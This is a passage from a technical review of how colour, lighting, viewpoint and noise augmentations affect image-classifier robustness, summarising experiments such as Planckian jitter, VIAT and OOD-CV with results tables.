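| CIFAR-10, imitated errors | 79.7% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 76.8% | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-100, imitated errors | 52.6% | 61.3% | 64.5% | 67.0% |
| Raw photographs, correct balance | 79.2% | 79.0% | 79.1% | 79.9% |
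| Raw photographs, wrong balance | 73.4% | 77.1% | 77.9% | 78.8% |

On CIFAR-100, the simulated white-balance errors lowered accuracy by 24.2 points. The white-balance augmentation recovered 14.4 of those points but lowered accuracy on the original images by 3.3. This comparison favours the new method, since the same program produced the colour casts in the training and test images. The last two rows are better evidence. For these, Afifi and Brown used standard photo software to render 518 raw photographs, which hold the sensor's values from before white balance, with correct and incorrect settings. The incorrect settings lowered accuracy by 5.8 points, and the augmentation recovered 5.4 of them. Accuracy on correctly balanced images rose by only 0.7 points, so a general improvement in the classifier explains little of the gain.

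RGB jitter came within a percentage point of the more elaborate method on the raw photographs. It did better than HSV jitter under wrong white balance, possibly because it can tint a grey wall and HSV jitter cannot. Correcting the test images with a separate program raised the undefended AlexNet's accuracy from 73.4% to 77.2% without retraining.

### Imitating a different light source

Even with a perfect camera, the light itself changes between candlelight, noon and shade. Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2022), in *Planckian Jitter*, imitate this with the physics of a black body, an ideal object whose glow depends only on its temperature $T$. Planck's law gives the intensity at each wavelength $\lambda$:

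$$\sigma_T(\lambda) = \frac{2\pi h c^2}{\lambda^5\left(e^{hc/(kT\lambda)}-1\right)}$$

Here $h$ is Planck's constant, $c$ the speed of light and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. The formula gives about a quarter as much blue light (450 nanometres) as red (650 nanometres) at 3,000 K, and nearly three times as much blue as red at 15,000 K.

Planckian jitter picks a random temperature between 3,000 K and 15,000 K, converts the spectrum of a black body at that temperature to red, green and blue multipliers, and scales the image's channels by them. It then changes brightness and contrast. Unlike a hue shift, it tints greys and cannot turn a red mug green. It is still an approximation because it rescales the channels of a finished photograph, a method Afifi and Brown found inadequate for undoing camera errors.

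Zini and colleagues used this augmentation in self-supervised training, which needs no labels. Their main method, SimSiam, trains a network to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of the same image. They then kept the network fixed and trained a linear classifier on its vectors, using the labels for a particular task.

After such pretraining on ImageNet, they trained classifiers for birds and for fruit and vegetables, then relit the test images at different colour temperatures. With Planckian jitter, accuracy stayed nearly constant between 4,000 K and 14,000 K, whereas with the default colour jitter it fell as the light moved away from white. The test light came from the same formula as the training light, so the experiment confirms that the network learned the intended invariance but does not establish how it would perform in real rooms.

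### When colour is evidence for the class

Cars and chairs come in many colours, so a classifier loses little by ignoring their colour. Colour is much more informative for flowers, birds and fruit, so training a network to ignore it can do harm. Zini and colleagues compared the two kinds of jitter after self-supervised training on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images of 64 × 64 pixels in 200 classes. The classifiers for Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flower) and CUB-200 (200 species of bird) used images of the same small size.

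| Colour augmentation in pretraining | Tiny-ImageNet | Flowers-102 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.06% | 37.65% | 18.76% |
| Default jitter with random greyscale | 33.12% | 46.27% | 19.36% |
| Default jitter without greyscale | 31.62% | 40.39% | 21.90% |
| Planckian jitter | 30.95% | 52.35% | 25.12% |

Planckian jitter was about 6 points better than the default on both flowers and birds, but about 2 points worse on Tiny-ImageNet, whose classes depend less on colour. These are ordinary test images, so the figures measure how useful the learned features are but not their robustness to a shift.

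A similar experiment at 32 × 32 pixels, with pretraining on CIFAR-100, tested parts of the augmentation separately. On Flowers-102, accuracy was 30.00% with the default jitter and 42.75% with Planckian jitter, but changing only brightness and contrast gave 41.96%. Most of the gain on flowers therefore came from not changing hue and saturation. Imitating the light source mattered far more on CIFAR-100, where it raised accuracy from 31.78% to 47.31%, still well below the default jitter's 59.93%.

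Planckian jitter's advantage on flowers disappeared with larger images. After pretraining on ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, the default jitter scored 93.16% on Flowers-102 and Planckian jitter 90.29%, although Planckian jitter kept a small lead on birds. Zini and colleagues suspected that colour was less necessary because petal shape and texture were visible at this size. They tested this by shrinking the test images to 64 pixels and enlarging them again, which removes fine detail. Accuracy fell to 49.23% with the default jitter and 70.13% with Planckian jitter. When they instead removed the colour from full-size test images, the default network dropped only from 92.73% to 89.51%, whereas the Planckian one dropped from 88.97% to 21.38%. A network that keeps colour information can come to depend on it so heavily that it fails without it.

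The two kinds of feature complement each other. Joining the vectors from both networks gave 93.99% on the full-size flowers and 60.70% on the birds, compared with 93.13% and 56.16% for two networks that both used the default jitter. This approach requires training and running two networks.

Lengyel and colleagues varied how useful colour was for classifying coloured handwritten digits. In one test, the network had to identify both the digit and its colour (red, green or blue), and some combinations were rare in training. A standard network reached 71.6% accuracy, while the same network with greyscale input reached 24.2%. No network without colour information could do much better than a third, because it has to guess among three colours. Colour jitter also made the task practically unlearnable.

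In a second test, each of the ten digits had its own typical hue, 36 degrees from its neighbours, and the experimenters gradually increased the spread around that hue. When the spread was small, networks trained with colour jitter could not use colour to help identify the digits. Once the standard deviation reached about 48 degrees, colour had become noise, and a network built to ignore hue did better than one built to use it.

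The network that used hue in these tests was colour-equivariant, meaning that a change of hue in the input changes its internal features predictably instead of leaving them the same. It applies each learned filter in three versions, 120 degrees of hue apart. It can therefore apply what it learns about the shape of a red digit to green and blue ones, while still telling the colours apart. It reached 91.4% on the task of naming both digit and colour.

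### Shifting colour and brightness at test time

For photographs, Lengyel and colleagues rotated the hue of the test images by between −180 and 180 degrees and averaged the accuracy over all the shifts. They trained each kind of network from scratch on every dataset, except that they did not run AugMix on ImageNet.

| Training | Flowers-102, original | Flowers-102, shifted | Stanford Cars, original | Stanford Cars, shifted | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, shifted |
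|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No colour augmentation | 66.8% | 13.4% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Colour jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| AugMix | 75.5% | 16.0% | 82.3% | 68.7% | – | – |
| Equivariant network with jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% |

Colour jitter removed almost all of the loss in accuracy. AugMix, whose standard operations include no hue shift, gave the highest accuracy in the table on the original flowers but barely helped on the shifted ones. The equivariant network beat the ordinary one by over 5 points on flowers when both used jitter, which suggests that jitter alone had discarded useful colour information. On ImageNet, the equivariant network was less accurate than the ordinary one, perhaps because the experimenters had narrowed it to keep the number of parameters equal. The 2024 paper *Learning Color Equivariant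 Representations* extends the design to saturation and reports lower error than its baselines on cars and on breeds of cats and dogs.

Rotating hue by 180 degrees is a harsh test, and no ordinary lamp would cause such a change. Hu and Shi (2022), in *Impact of Color Variation on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, instead blended ImageNet photographs with a flat colour at 40% opacity. ResNet-50 scored 85.8% on the clean images and between 79.4% and 82.7% after blending with black, grey or white, but only 51.7% with green and 49.3% with magenta. All these overlays reduce contrast by the same proportion, so the much larger losses with green and magenta come from the tint. Training with AugMix reduced these losses.

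In *Impact of Light and Shadow on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2023) multiplied every channel by a factor and clipped the result. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 85.8% to 80.0% at half brightness, 71.6% at double brightness and 53.9% at 2.9 times the original brightness. Overexposure does more harm than darkening at least partly because clipping turns every channel value above 127 into 255 at double brightness.

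The clean accuracy in both experiments is suspiciously high, since ResNet-50 normally scores about 76% on ImageNet's validation set. Some of the 50,000 photographs may have come from the training set. The ranking of the distortions is probably sound, but the exact drops in accuracy may not apply to new photographs.

### Recent tests with real lights and cameras

A program cannot restore detail that a camera failed to record, so some researchers vary the light and camera settings when taking the photographs. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduced ImageNet-ES, a set of photographs of ImageNet pictures on a screen, taken with the room lights on or off. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES-Diverse, which has 192,000 photographs of printed pictures. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that a screen emits its own light,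 whereas a print depends on the light in the room, and that the newer set has six lighting conditions.

How experimenters print and photograph the pictures greatly affects the scores. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) printed 20 of the same source pictures and photographed them at five light levels with four combinations of print size and zoom (*Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*). The table gives accuracy with the camera's automatic exposure. OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2 is a Meta network pretrained on unlabelled images.

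| Model | ImageNet-ES-Diverse | New photographs, small print | New photographs, large print with zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 11.7% | 20.0% | 71.3% |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 26.0% | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| OpenCLIP (larger version) | 42.7% | 80.7% | 95.0% |
| DINOv2 (larger version) | 53.3% | 89.0% | 95.0% |

Augmentation added 44 points on the small prints and almost nothing on the large ones at the same light levels. The small prints had lost fine detail and showed printing artefacts, so most of that gain probably came from robustness to poor image quality rather than to lighting.

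Bad exposure still lowers the pretrained models' accuracy. On the large prints, DINOv2 fell from 95.0% with automatic exposure to an average of 68.6% over 27 manual settings, and ResNet-50 fell from 71.3% to 41.0%. Some of those settings presumably left the photograph so close to black or white that no classifier could recognise the object. With only 20 pictures, small differences between models mean little. The newest networks in the comparison date from 2023, so it doesn't show how models released in 2025 or 2026 would do.

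Recent work also finds that large-scale pretraining does not remove sensitivity to lighting. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested six models from OpenAI and Meta under nine kinds of edit, including brightness and contrast changes. The models' image vectors were generally not robust to these edits, and classifiers that used the vectors lost accuracy. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) shows that a linear classifier can predict camera and lighting settings from frozen networks' image vectors on ImageNet-ES with accuracy far above chance. Fully invariant vectors would not contain this information, but its presence does not necessarily cause misclassification.

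The scoring rule can hide sensitivity too. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) tested LLaVA and Phi-3-V, two models that answer questions about images in text, on sorting photographs into public and private. LLaVA was the most robust to changes in brightness. Phi-3-V also looked fairly robust, but partly because the scoring rule counted unclear answers as private. Its answers varied more with the lighting than its scores did.

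### Choosing the range of colour change

Augmentation should cover the lighting and cameras the classifier will be used with. Colour temperatures from 3,000 K to 15,000 K suit most daylight and ordinary lamps, but not coloured stage lights or sodium street lamps, whose light is unlike that of a black body. Where cameras make white-balance errors, tints that also affect greys are more relevant than hue shifts.

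The largest safe hue shift depends on how far apart the classes are in hue. Suppose two kinds of flower have the same shape but hues of 10 and 50 degrees. Random shifts of up to 20 degrees keep them apart. With shifts of up to 40 degrees, a flower at 30 degrees could be either kind, and the training labels conflict, just as they do when a 6 is turned upside down and looks like a 9. The largest safe shift is at most half the distance between the classes, and less if hue already varies within each class.

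Brightness and contrast can vary more widely, until clipping or darkness hides the object. Outside classification, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) found in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* that augmentation that varied hue cut a robot's success on colour-dependent tasks from 78.8% to 48.8%, whereas holding hue fixed while varying other image properties gave 95.0%.

If shape and texture are enough to separate the classes, a developer can use stronger colour changes, as with the full-size flowers. Testing the trained classifier on greyscale copies shows how much it still uses colour. A small drop in accuracy is reassuring for cars. But for classes that differ mainly in colour, it would mean that the classifier could not tell them apart even in colour, so the developer also needs to check the accuracy for each class on unaltered images.

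## Viewpoint, pose and position

Moving the camera or turning an object changes the shapes in a picture, whereas changing the colour or lighting leaves every object in the same place. Augmentation can imitate some of these changes in shape from a single photograph, but others require pictures of the object from more than one side.

### Changes within the image and changes of viewpoint

Flips, crops, shifts, rotations and changes of scale are image-plane transformations, which move pixels around within the flat picture. One formula covers all of them:

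$$I'(u) = I(Au + b)$$

For each position $u$ in the new image, the program copies the colour at position $Au+b$ in the original. The vector $b$ shifts the picture, and the 2 × 2 matrix $A$ flips, rotates or rescales it. A crop shifts and enlarges the picture so that part of it falls outside the frame. Apart from filler at the edges, everything in the new image comes from the original.

Tilting the camera sideways or zooming in has almost the same effect as rotating or enlarging the photograph. But moving the camera to a new place shifts nearby things further across the picture than distant ones. In the simplest camera model, a sideways move of distance $d$ shifts a point at depth $Z$ by $fd/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000 and the camera moves 10 centimetres, a mug half a metre away shifts by 200 pixels and a wall two metres away by 50. Shifting the whole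 photograph by a single amount cannot reproduce both changes. The move also uncovers a strip of wall that the mug used to hide.

A program that estimated depth could move the mug and the wall separately, but it would have no pixels for the strip of wall this uncovered. The back of the mug poses the same problem. If two mugs differ only by a logo on the back, their front photographs are the same, so any operation on the pixels gives the same result for both and cannot produce correct views of both backs. The missing information has to come from outside the photograph. Flipping a picture of a car's left side gives a good picture of its right side, but only because cars are nearly symmetrical. A generative model can draw a plausible back for a mug, but it relies on photographs of other mugs.

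Pose is an object's position and orientation relative to the camera. Turning a mug by 30 degrees gives the same view of it as walking 30 degrees around it, although the background and the lighting on the mug may differ. Researchers therefore often treat pose and viewpoint as the same problem.

### Which part of random resized cropping helps

Random resized cropping is a standard augmentation for ImageNet. The program picks a random share of the image's area, usually between 8% and 100%, varies the aspect ratio slightly, places the crop at random and resizes it to 224 × 224 pixels. A crop covering a quarter of the image doubles the height and width of the objects in it. Cropping therefore changes both their position and their scale, and the smallest crops may miss the labelled object.

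Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, separated the two effects by training a ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, on ImageNet with different parts of the operation and testing it on ordinary validation images.

| Training augmentation | Changes position | Changes scale | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed central crop) | No | No | 63.49% |
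| Central crop of random size | No | Yes | 67.84% |
| Fixed-size crop at a random place | Yes | No | 67.93% |
| Shift of up to 30% of width and height | Yes | No | 69.14% |
| Shift of up to 30%, then central crop of random size | Yes | Yes | 69.30% |
| Random resized crop | Yes | Yes | 70.05% |

Shifts alone account for 5.65 of the 6.56 points that the full operation adds. Varying the scale as well as shifting the image adds only 0.16 points, although varying the scale through random central crops raises accuracy by more than 4 points on its own. The benefits of the two seem to overlap, so changes of scale add little once a network has trained on large shifts.

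How often each crop size is used also matters. With the same limits of 8% and 100%, accuracy fell to 63.74% when sampling strongly favoured small crops, with an average crop of about 16% of the image. This is hardly better than no augmentation. Bouchacourt and colleagues explain that small crops make objects look larger in training than in the test. Favouring crops close to the full image avoided this mismatch but gave too little variety in scale, and accuracy was 69.32%.

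These are in-distribution accuracies, so they do not show whether random resized cropping protects a classifier against a shift in position or scale.

### Why networks are only partly invariant to small shifts

The gain from shifting images is surprising because a ResNet has some built-in tolerance of shifts. It is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position. If a mug moves to the right, the filters' responses to it move too. The network then averages each filter's responses over the whole image, which should discard the mug's position.

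The tolerance is only approximate because the network also reduces the resolution between layers, often by keeping every second value. Suppose a row of responses is 0, 5, 0, 5, 0, 5. Keeping the first, third and fifth values gives 0, 0, 0. If the image shifts by one pixel, keeping the same positions can give 5, 5, 5. Objects may also partly leave the frame when they move.

To measure how much invariance a trained network has, Bouchacourt and colleagues compared its internal vectors $f(x)$ and $f(T(x))$ for an image and a transformed copy:

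$$\mathrm{Inv}_T(x) = \frac{b - d\big(f(x), f(T(x))\big)}{b}$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. The baseline $b$ is the distance between the vector of one random image and that of a transformed copy of another. A score of 1 means full invariance. If $b$ is 0.8 and the shifted copy's vector lies 0.2 from the original's, the score is 0.75.

Training made the networks more invariant to shifts in position and to changes in colour and brightness, but less invariant to rotation. Their average invariance to zooming in did not change. Adding random resized crops and flips to training made them only slightly more invariant to shifts in position and barely more invariant to scale. Bouchacourt and colleagues conclude that most of the invariance comes from variation already present in the photographs. ImageNet has mugs in many positions but few upside-down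 ones, so a network will probably need rotated training images to handle rotated pictures.

The same measurements included a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. The ViT is not convolutional, but it became slightly more invariant to shifts than the ResNet.

Even small changes in an object's position or size can cause a classifier to mislabel it. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of vehicles and street objects and classified the images with Inception-v3, a Google network trained on ImageNet. For each object, they took 100 poses that the network classified correctly, changed one property of the pose to 100 random values, and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically 2 pixels for horizontal movement, 4.5 pixels for vertical movement, and, for size,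 a 5.4% change in the area of the box around the object.

These figures come from a search for the most damaging of many changes, so they don't mean that a 2-pixel shift usually changes the prediction. The starting poses were also random, and the network may barely have recognised some of them. Random horizontal moves, including large ones, caused an error 42% of the time.

### Failures on unusual poses

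In their main experiment, Alcorn and colleagues placed 30 objects from ImageNet classes, such as a school bus and a fire truck, in random positions and orientations. The classifier's median accuracy across the objects was 3.09%. It scored 83.23% on pictures of the same objects standing upright at normal distances, so poor rendering does not explain the failure. Lighting made little difference. Typical errors came from poses such as a bus lying on its roof, which are rare in photographs but occur after accidents.

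The figure overstates the problem in everyday conditions, since most random poses never occur on a road. Some of the random positions also placed the object far from the camera, where it would look very small, and most of the correct classifications were of nearby objects.

AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. But AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, which weakens the evidence that the models share a vulnerability.

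Photographs give a more moderate estimate. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) built a benchmark of the same name from ten classes of rigid object, such as cars and motorbikes, with separate test sets for unseen poses, shapes, textures, backgrounds and weather. For the pose test, they divided annotated photographs so that the training and test poses did not overlap, and added test photographs from the web. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on the benchmark's training images.

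| Training | In-distribution | Unseen poses | Unseen textures | Unseen weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 69.2% |
| With AugMix | 87.6% | 73.3% | 82.1% | 75.2% |
| With artistic textures painted over the images | 86.4% | 72.6% | 78.9% | 73.6% |
| With worst-case pixel changes | 83.7% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 72.6% |

The standard network's accuracy fell by 11.4 points on unseen poses. None of the three augmentations reduced this loss, although all of them improved accuracy on textures and weather. The slight declines on poses may be due to chance, since Zhao and colleagues report an uncertainty of about 2 points for the same network on unseen shapes. AugMix raised in-distribution accuracy by 2.4 points, but this gain did not carry over to poses. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the augmentations fail on poses because they mostly change an object's appearance rather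 than its geometry.

The 11.4 points may understate the difficulty. Many of the benchmark's photographs come from ImageNet, so pretraining could have included the poses that fine-tuning left out.

Pose also makes other shifts worse. Unseen weather alone lowered accuracy by 16.0 points, but unseen weather and poses together lowered it by 35.4 points, to 49.8%. The separate losses from weather and pose add up to only 27.4 points.

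*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that a ResNet-50 scored 85.60% on ordinary photographs from 100 ImageNet classes but 35.92% on ObjectNet, which has controlled camera angles. Viewpoint alone does not explain the whole difference of about 50 points, because ObjectNet also varies backgrounds and object rotation, and the two tests may not cover exactly the same classes.

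### Supplying views from other sides

Developers can supply the missing views by photographing each object from many directions or by rendering a 3D model of it. Both methods provide information about the hidden sides of those objects, but the classifier may still fail to recognise other objects of the same class from those sides.

Alcorn and colleagues added renders of their 30 objects in poses that caused errors to AlexNet's ImageNet training data. The network's median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. With a single 3D model for each class, the network could learn what one fire truck looks like from underneath without learning much about fire trucks in general.

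A third approach reconstructs the object from photographs. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a small network trained on pictures of one object from known camera positions. For any point in space and any viewing direction, it outputs a colour and a density. To render a pixel from a new position, the program follows the line of sight through that pixel and adds up the colours $c_m$ at a series of points along it:

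$$C = \sum_{m} T_m\,\alpha_m\,c_m, \qquad T_m = (1-\alpha_1)(1-\alpha_2)\cdots(1-\alpha_{m-1})$$

The opacity $\alpha_m$ comes from the density at point $m$, and $T_m$ is the share of light that passes through everything in front of that point. For example, if three points have opacities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, their colours get weights of 0.1, 0.81 and 0.045. The third point contributes little because the second hides most of it. A NeRF can produce views between the original photographs, but any side that doesn't appear in them remains unknown.

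### Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training

Ruan and colleagues use these reconstructions in viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT). Adversarial training searches for input changes that cause errors, then trains the classifier on the changed inputs. In VIAT, the change is a new camera position.

A viewpoint $v$ consists of six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its displacement. For object $i$ with label $y_i$, let $R_i(v)$ be the image rendered from viewpoint $v$, and let $p_i$ be a probability distribution over viewpoints. With classifier parameters $\theta$, the objective is

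$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{p_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\big[L(\theta;\,R_i(v),\,y_i)\big] + \lambda H(p_i)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for viewpoints where the classifier's loss $L$ is high, and the outer minimisation adjusts the classifier to lower its loss there. Ordinary augmentation also minimises an expected loss, but over a fixed distribution that the developer chooses rather than one that changes with the classifier's weaknesses.

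The term $H(p_i)$ is the distribution's entropy, which is larger when the viewpoints are more spread out, and $\lambda$ is a weight set to 0.01. Without the entropy term, the search could settle on a single bad viewpoint. If a classifier recognises a mug from the side but fails from directly above and from low behind it, training only on the view from above could leave the other failure in place. VIAT therefore describes each $p_i$ as a mixture of 15 Gaussian distributions, which can cover several separate regions of bad viewpoints.

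In practice, training goes as follows:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary photographs, and build a NeRF of each object from pictures taken on many sides.
2. Sample 100 viewpoints for an object from its current distribution, render them and compute the classifier's loss on each picture.
3. Move the distribution towards the viewpoints with higher loss, and repeat this 50 times.
4. Draw new viewpoints from the finished distributions and render the objects from there.
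5. Train the classifier on these renders with the correct labels, mixed with ordinary photographs at a ratio of 1 to 32.
6. Before each further pass through the data, update the distribution for one randomly chosen object in each class, then return to step 4.

Updating only some of the objects saves a lot of computation. The program also draws half of the viewpoints from the distribution of another object in the same class, which reduces overfitting to each object's own list of bad viewpoints. This works because the classifier tends to misclassify similar objects from similar directions.

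### Results on new objects and real photographs

For these experiments, Ruan and colleagues built IM3D, a set of 1,000 synthetic objects from 100 ImageNet classes. They used nine objects from each class for training and kept the tenth for testing. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on the held-out objects seen from viewpoints that the VIAT search selected.

| Training | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-50, selected viewpoints | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, selected viewpoints |
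|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.60% | 8.98% | 92.88% | 29.10% |
| With renders from common viewpoints | 85.76% | 19.30% | 92.78% | 46.48% |
| With renders from random viewpoints | 85.82% | 33.52% | 92.78% | 67.34% |
| VIAT | 85.70% | 59.61% | 92.56% | 83.13% |

VIAT improved both networks by more than 50 points but hardly changed their accuracy on ordinary photographs, so a general improvement in the classifier cannot explain the gain. Random renders alone produced about half of this gain for ResNet-50 and 71% for the transformer. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having any 3D variation.

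Classifiers did much better on held-out objects here than in Alcorn and colleagues' experiment. An important reason may be that training used nine objects per class instead of one, although the networks and the range of poses also differed. VIAT's camera could circle the object but stayed above it and could not move far off centre.

The selected viewpoints are deliberately hard. In a separate test, viewpoints found by random search fooled ResNet-50 64.12% of the time, compared with 92.13% for those found by the VIAT search. A low score on selected viewpoints therefore doesn't estimate accuracy from a typical odd angle.

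Ruan and colleagues also used the search to build ImageNet-V+, a test set of about 100,000 renders of 1,000 objects from the same 100 classes. The best of 40 standard models from 2023 or earlier scored 29.37%, while ViT-B/16 trained with VIAT scored 75.49%. The comparison probably favours VIAT, because its classifier had learned only those 100 classes. The test may also include objects that VIAT trained on, since it has the same classes and number of objects as IM3D. The results on held-out objects are more reliable.

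The gains were much smaller on real photographs. All the figures below are for ResNet-50.

| Test set | Photographs only | With random renders | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 35.92% | 36.02% | 37.39% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.03% | 18.65% | 20.32% |
| ImageNet-R | 45.06% | 45.09% | 46.51% |
| MIRO (objects seen from many sides) | 57.41% | 58.78% | 65.86% |
| CO3D (objects seen from many sides) | 64.68% | 64.90% | 66.04% |

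VIAT added 1.5 points on ObjectNet and almost as much on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, which were not designed to test viewpoint, so the ObjectNet gain may have little to do with camera angle. The 8.5-point gain on MIRO is better evidence that training on renders can help with real changes of viewpoint. On videos of everyday objects, the gain ranged from 0.5 points for shoes to 5.5 for cameras. Renders can differ from photographs in texture, lighting and background, so a classifier may learn to handle odd viewpoints in renders without transferring much of that ability to photographs.

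*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, reports that CLIP and BLIP still performed poorly on images from adversarial viewpoints, despite web-scale pretraining on images and text. This result is too old to show how web-trained models from 2025 or 2026 perform. Newer training sets may contain more unusual views, but people still tend to photograph objects from a few familiar angles, so a larger collection can have the same gap.

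### Unseen combinations of category and viewpoint

Collecting images of every object from every side takes a lot of work. Fewer images would be needed if a network could learn what a side view looks like from some cars and apply this to a car it had seen only from the front. Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *On the Capability of Neural Networks to Generalize to Unseen Category-Pose Combinations*, tested whether networks can do this.

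Each dataset was a grid, with categories as rows and viewpoints as columns. One had 15,000 realistic renders of five car models. The viewpoint ran from the front of the car to its side in five steps of 18 degrees, which gave 25 combinations of model and viewpoint. Another had photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle on a turntable, taken from six directions, which gave 36 combinations. Two more used handwritten digits at different positions or sizes.

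Madan and colleagues held out one combination from each row and each column, so the test contained every category and every viewpoint exactly once. For the cars, this left 20 combinations for training. They trained networks from scratch on different numbers of these combinations, always with the same total number of images. With 3,400 car images, for instance, there are 340 images per combination when training on 10 combinations and 170 when training on all 20.

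The networks had to classify both the category and the viewpoint. Madan and colleagues scored them by the geometric mean of the two accuracies, so 90% on category and 40% on viewpoint would give 60%. As training covered more combinations of category and viewpoint, this score rose on the held-out combinations in all four datasets. Accuracy fell on new images of the combinations used in training, because each had fewer examples. An ordinary test set would therefore have favoured the less varied training data.

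The score also rose when the team started with the viewpoints nearest to the held-out ones and added increasingly distant ones. This suggests that extra combinations do more than bring the training views closer to the test views. Accuracy on category or viewpoint alone did not always increase, which the geometric mean hides.

Separate networks for category and viewpoint did much better on held-out combinations of category and viewpoint than a single network for both. On the combinations used in training, the single network did equally well or slightly better. The separate networks kept their advantage even when they were much smaller than the single network, so extra capacity does not explain it.

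Madan and colleagues link the difference to how individual units inside the network respond. A unit helps with new combinations if it responds strongly to one category and equally strongly from every viewpoint. They measure the first property as selectivity $S$ and the second as invariance $V$:

$$S = \frac{\hat a - \bar a}{\hat a + \bar a}, \qquad V = 1 - (a_{\max} - a_{\min}), \qquad \Gamma = \sqrt{S\,V}$$

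Here $\hat a$ is the unit's average response to its preferred category, $\bar a$ is its average response to the others, and $a_{\max}$ and $a_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest responses to the preferred category across viewpoints. For example, if a unit's responses to a Thunderbird from three viewpoints are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, and its average response to other cars is 0.2, then $S$, $V$ and the combined score $\Gamma$ are all 0.6. Scores rose as training covered more combinations and were higher in separate networks. A network that must also identify the viewpoint has to keep information about it, which makes invariance to viewpoint harder to learn.

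When the number of images is fixed, the experiment supports spreading them over more combinations of class and viewpoint, although this somewhat lowers accuracy on combinations seen in training. The networks were not pretrained and learned at most nine categories, so the right balance may differ for a large pretrained model. Unseen combinations of class and artistic style raise a similar question, although style affects how an object is drawn or painted rather than the angle from which it is seen.

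## Mixed, learned and stylised transformations

Colour jitter and rendered viewpoints prepare a classifier for changes that the developer expects. Other augmentations do not imitate any particular change in lighting, camera or pose. They are meant to help the classifier handle unforeseen distortions as well, so their designers usually test it on ImageNet-C and try to keep that benchmark's 15 corruptions out of training.

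### Training with added noise

The simplest of these augmentations adds random noise to every pixel. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-50 this way on ImageNet, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. At each training step, they picked a standard deviation between 0 and 0.4, added Gaussian noise of that size independently to each pixel, and clipped the result. The table also includes a network trained with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mix of simple operations such as rotations.

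| Test images | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Zoom blur | 36.6% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
| Average of 12 corruptions | 50.9% | 57.4% | 58.8% |

Noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 25 points but lowered it by about 10 points on fog and 9 on contrast. Almost all of the 6.5-point rise in the average comes from the three noise corruptions, one of which the network had trained on. Average accuracy on the other nine corruptions rose from 53.5% to 53.7%.

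The measured benefit of noise training depends on the score used. In the same team's experiments on CIFAR-10-C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, noise training raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 82.9% but lowered mean corruption error only from 100 to 98. Here, mean corruption error divides the error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error instead of AlexNet's. Noise training adds errors on fog, where the ordinary network makes few, so those errors count heavily after the division.

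### The frequency account

Yin and colleagues attribute this trade-off to the frequencies each corruption affects. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change gradually across the picture, like the shading on a wall, and high-frequency waves change from one pixel to the next.

In an invented row of four pixels that all have the value 100, noise might change the values to 110, 90, 110 and 90, while fog might change them all to 130. Averaging neighbouring pairs restores the noisy row to 100 but leaves the foggy row at 130. Discarding fine detail can therefore protect a network against noise but not against fog.

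To compare corruptions, Yin and colleagues measured what share of the change that a corruption $C$ makes to an image $X$ is high-frequency:

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}$$

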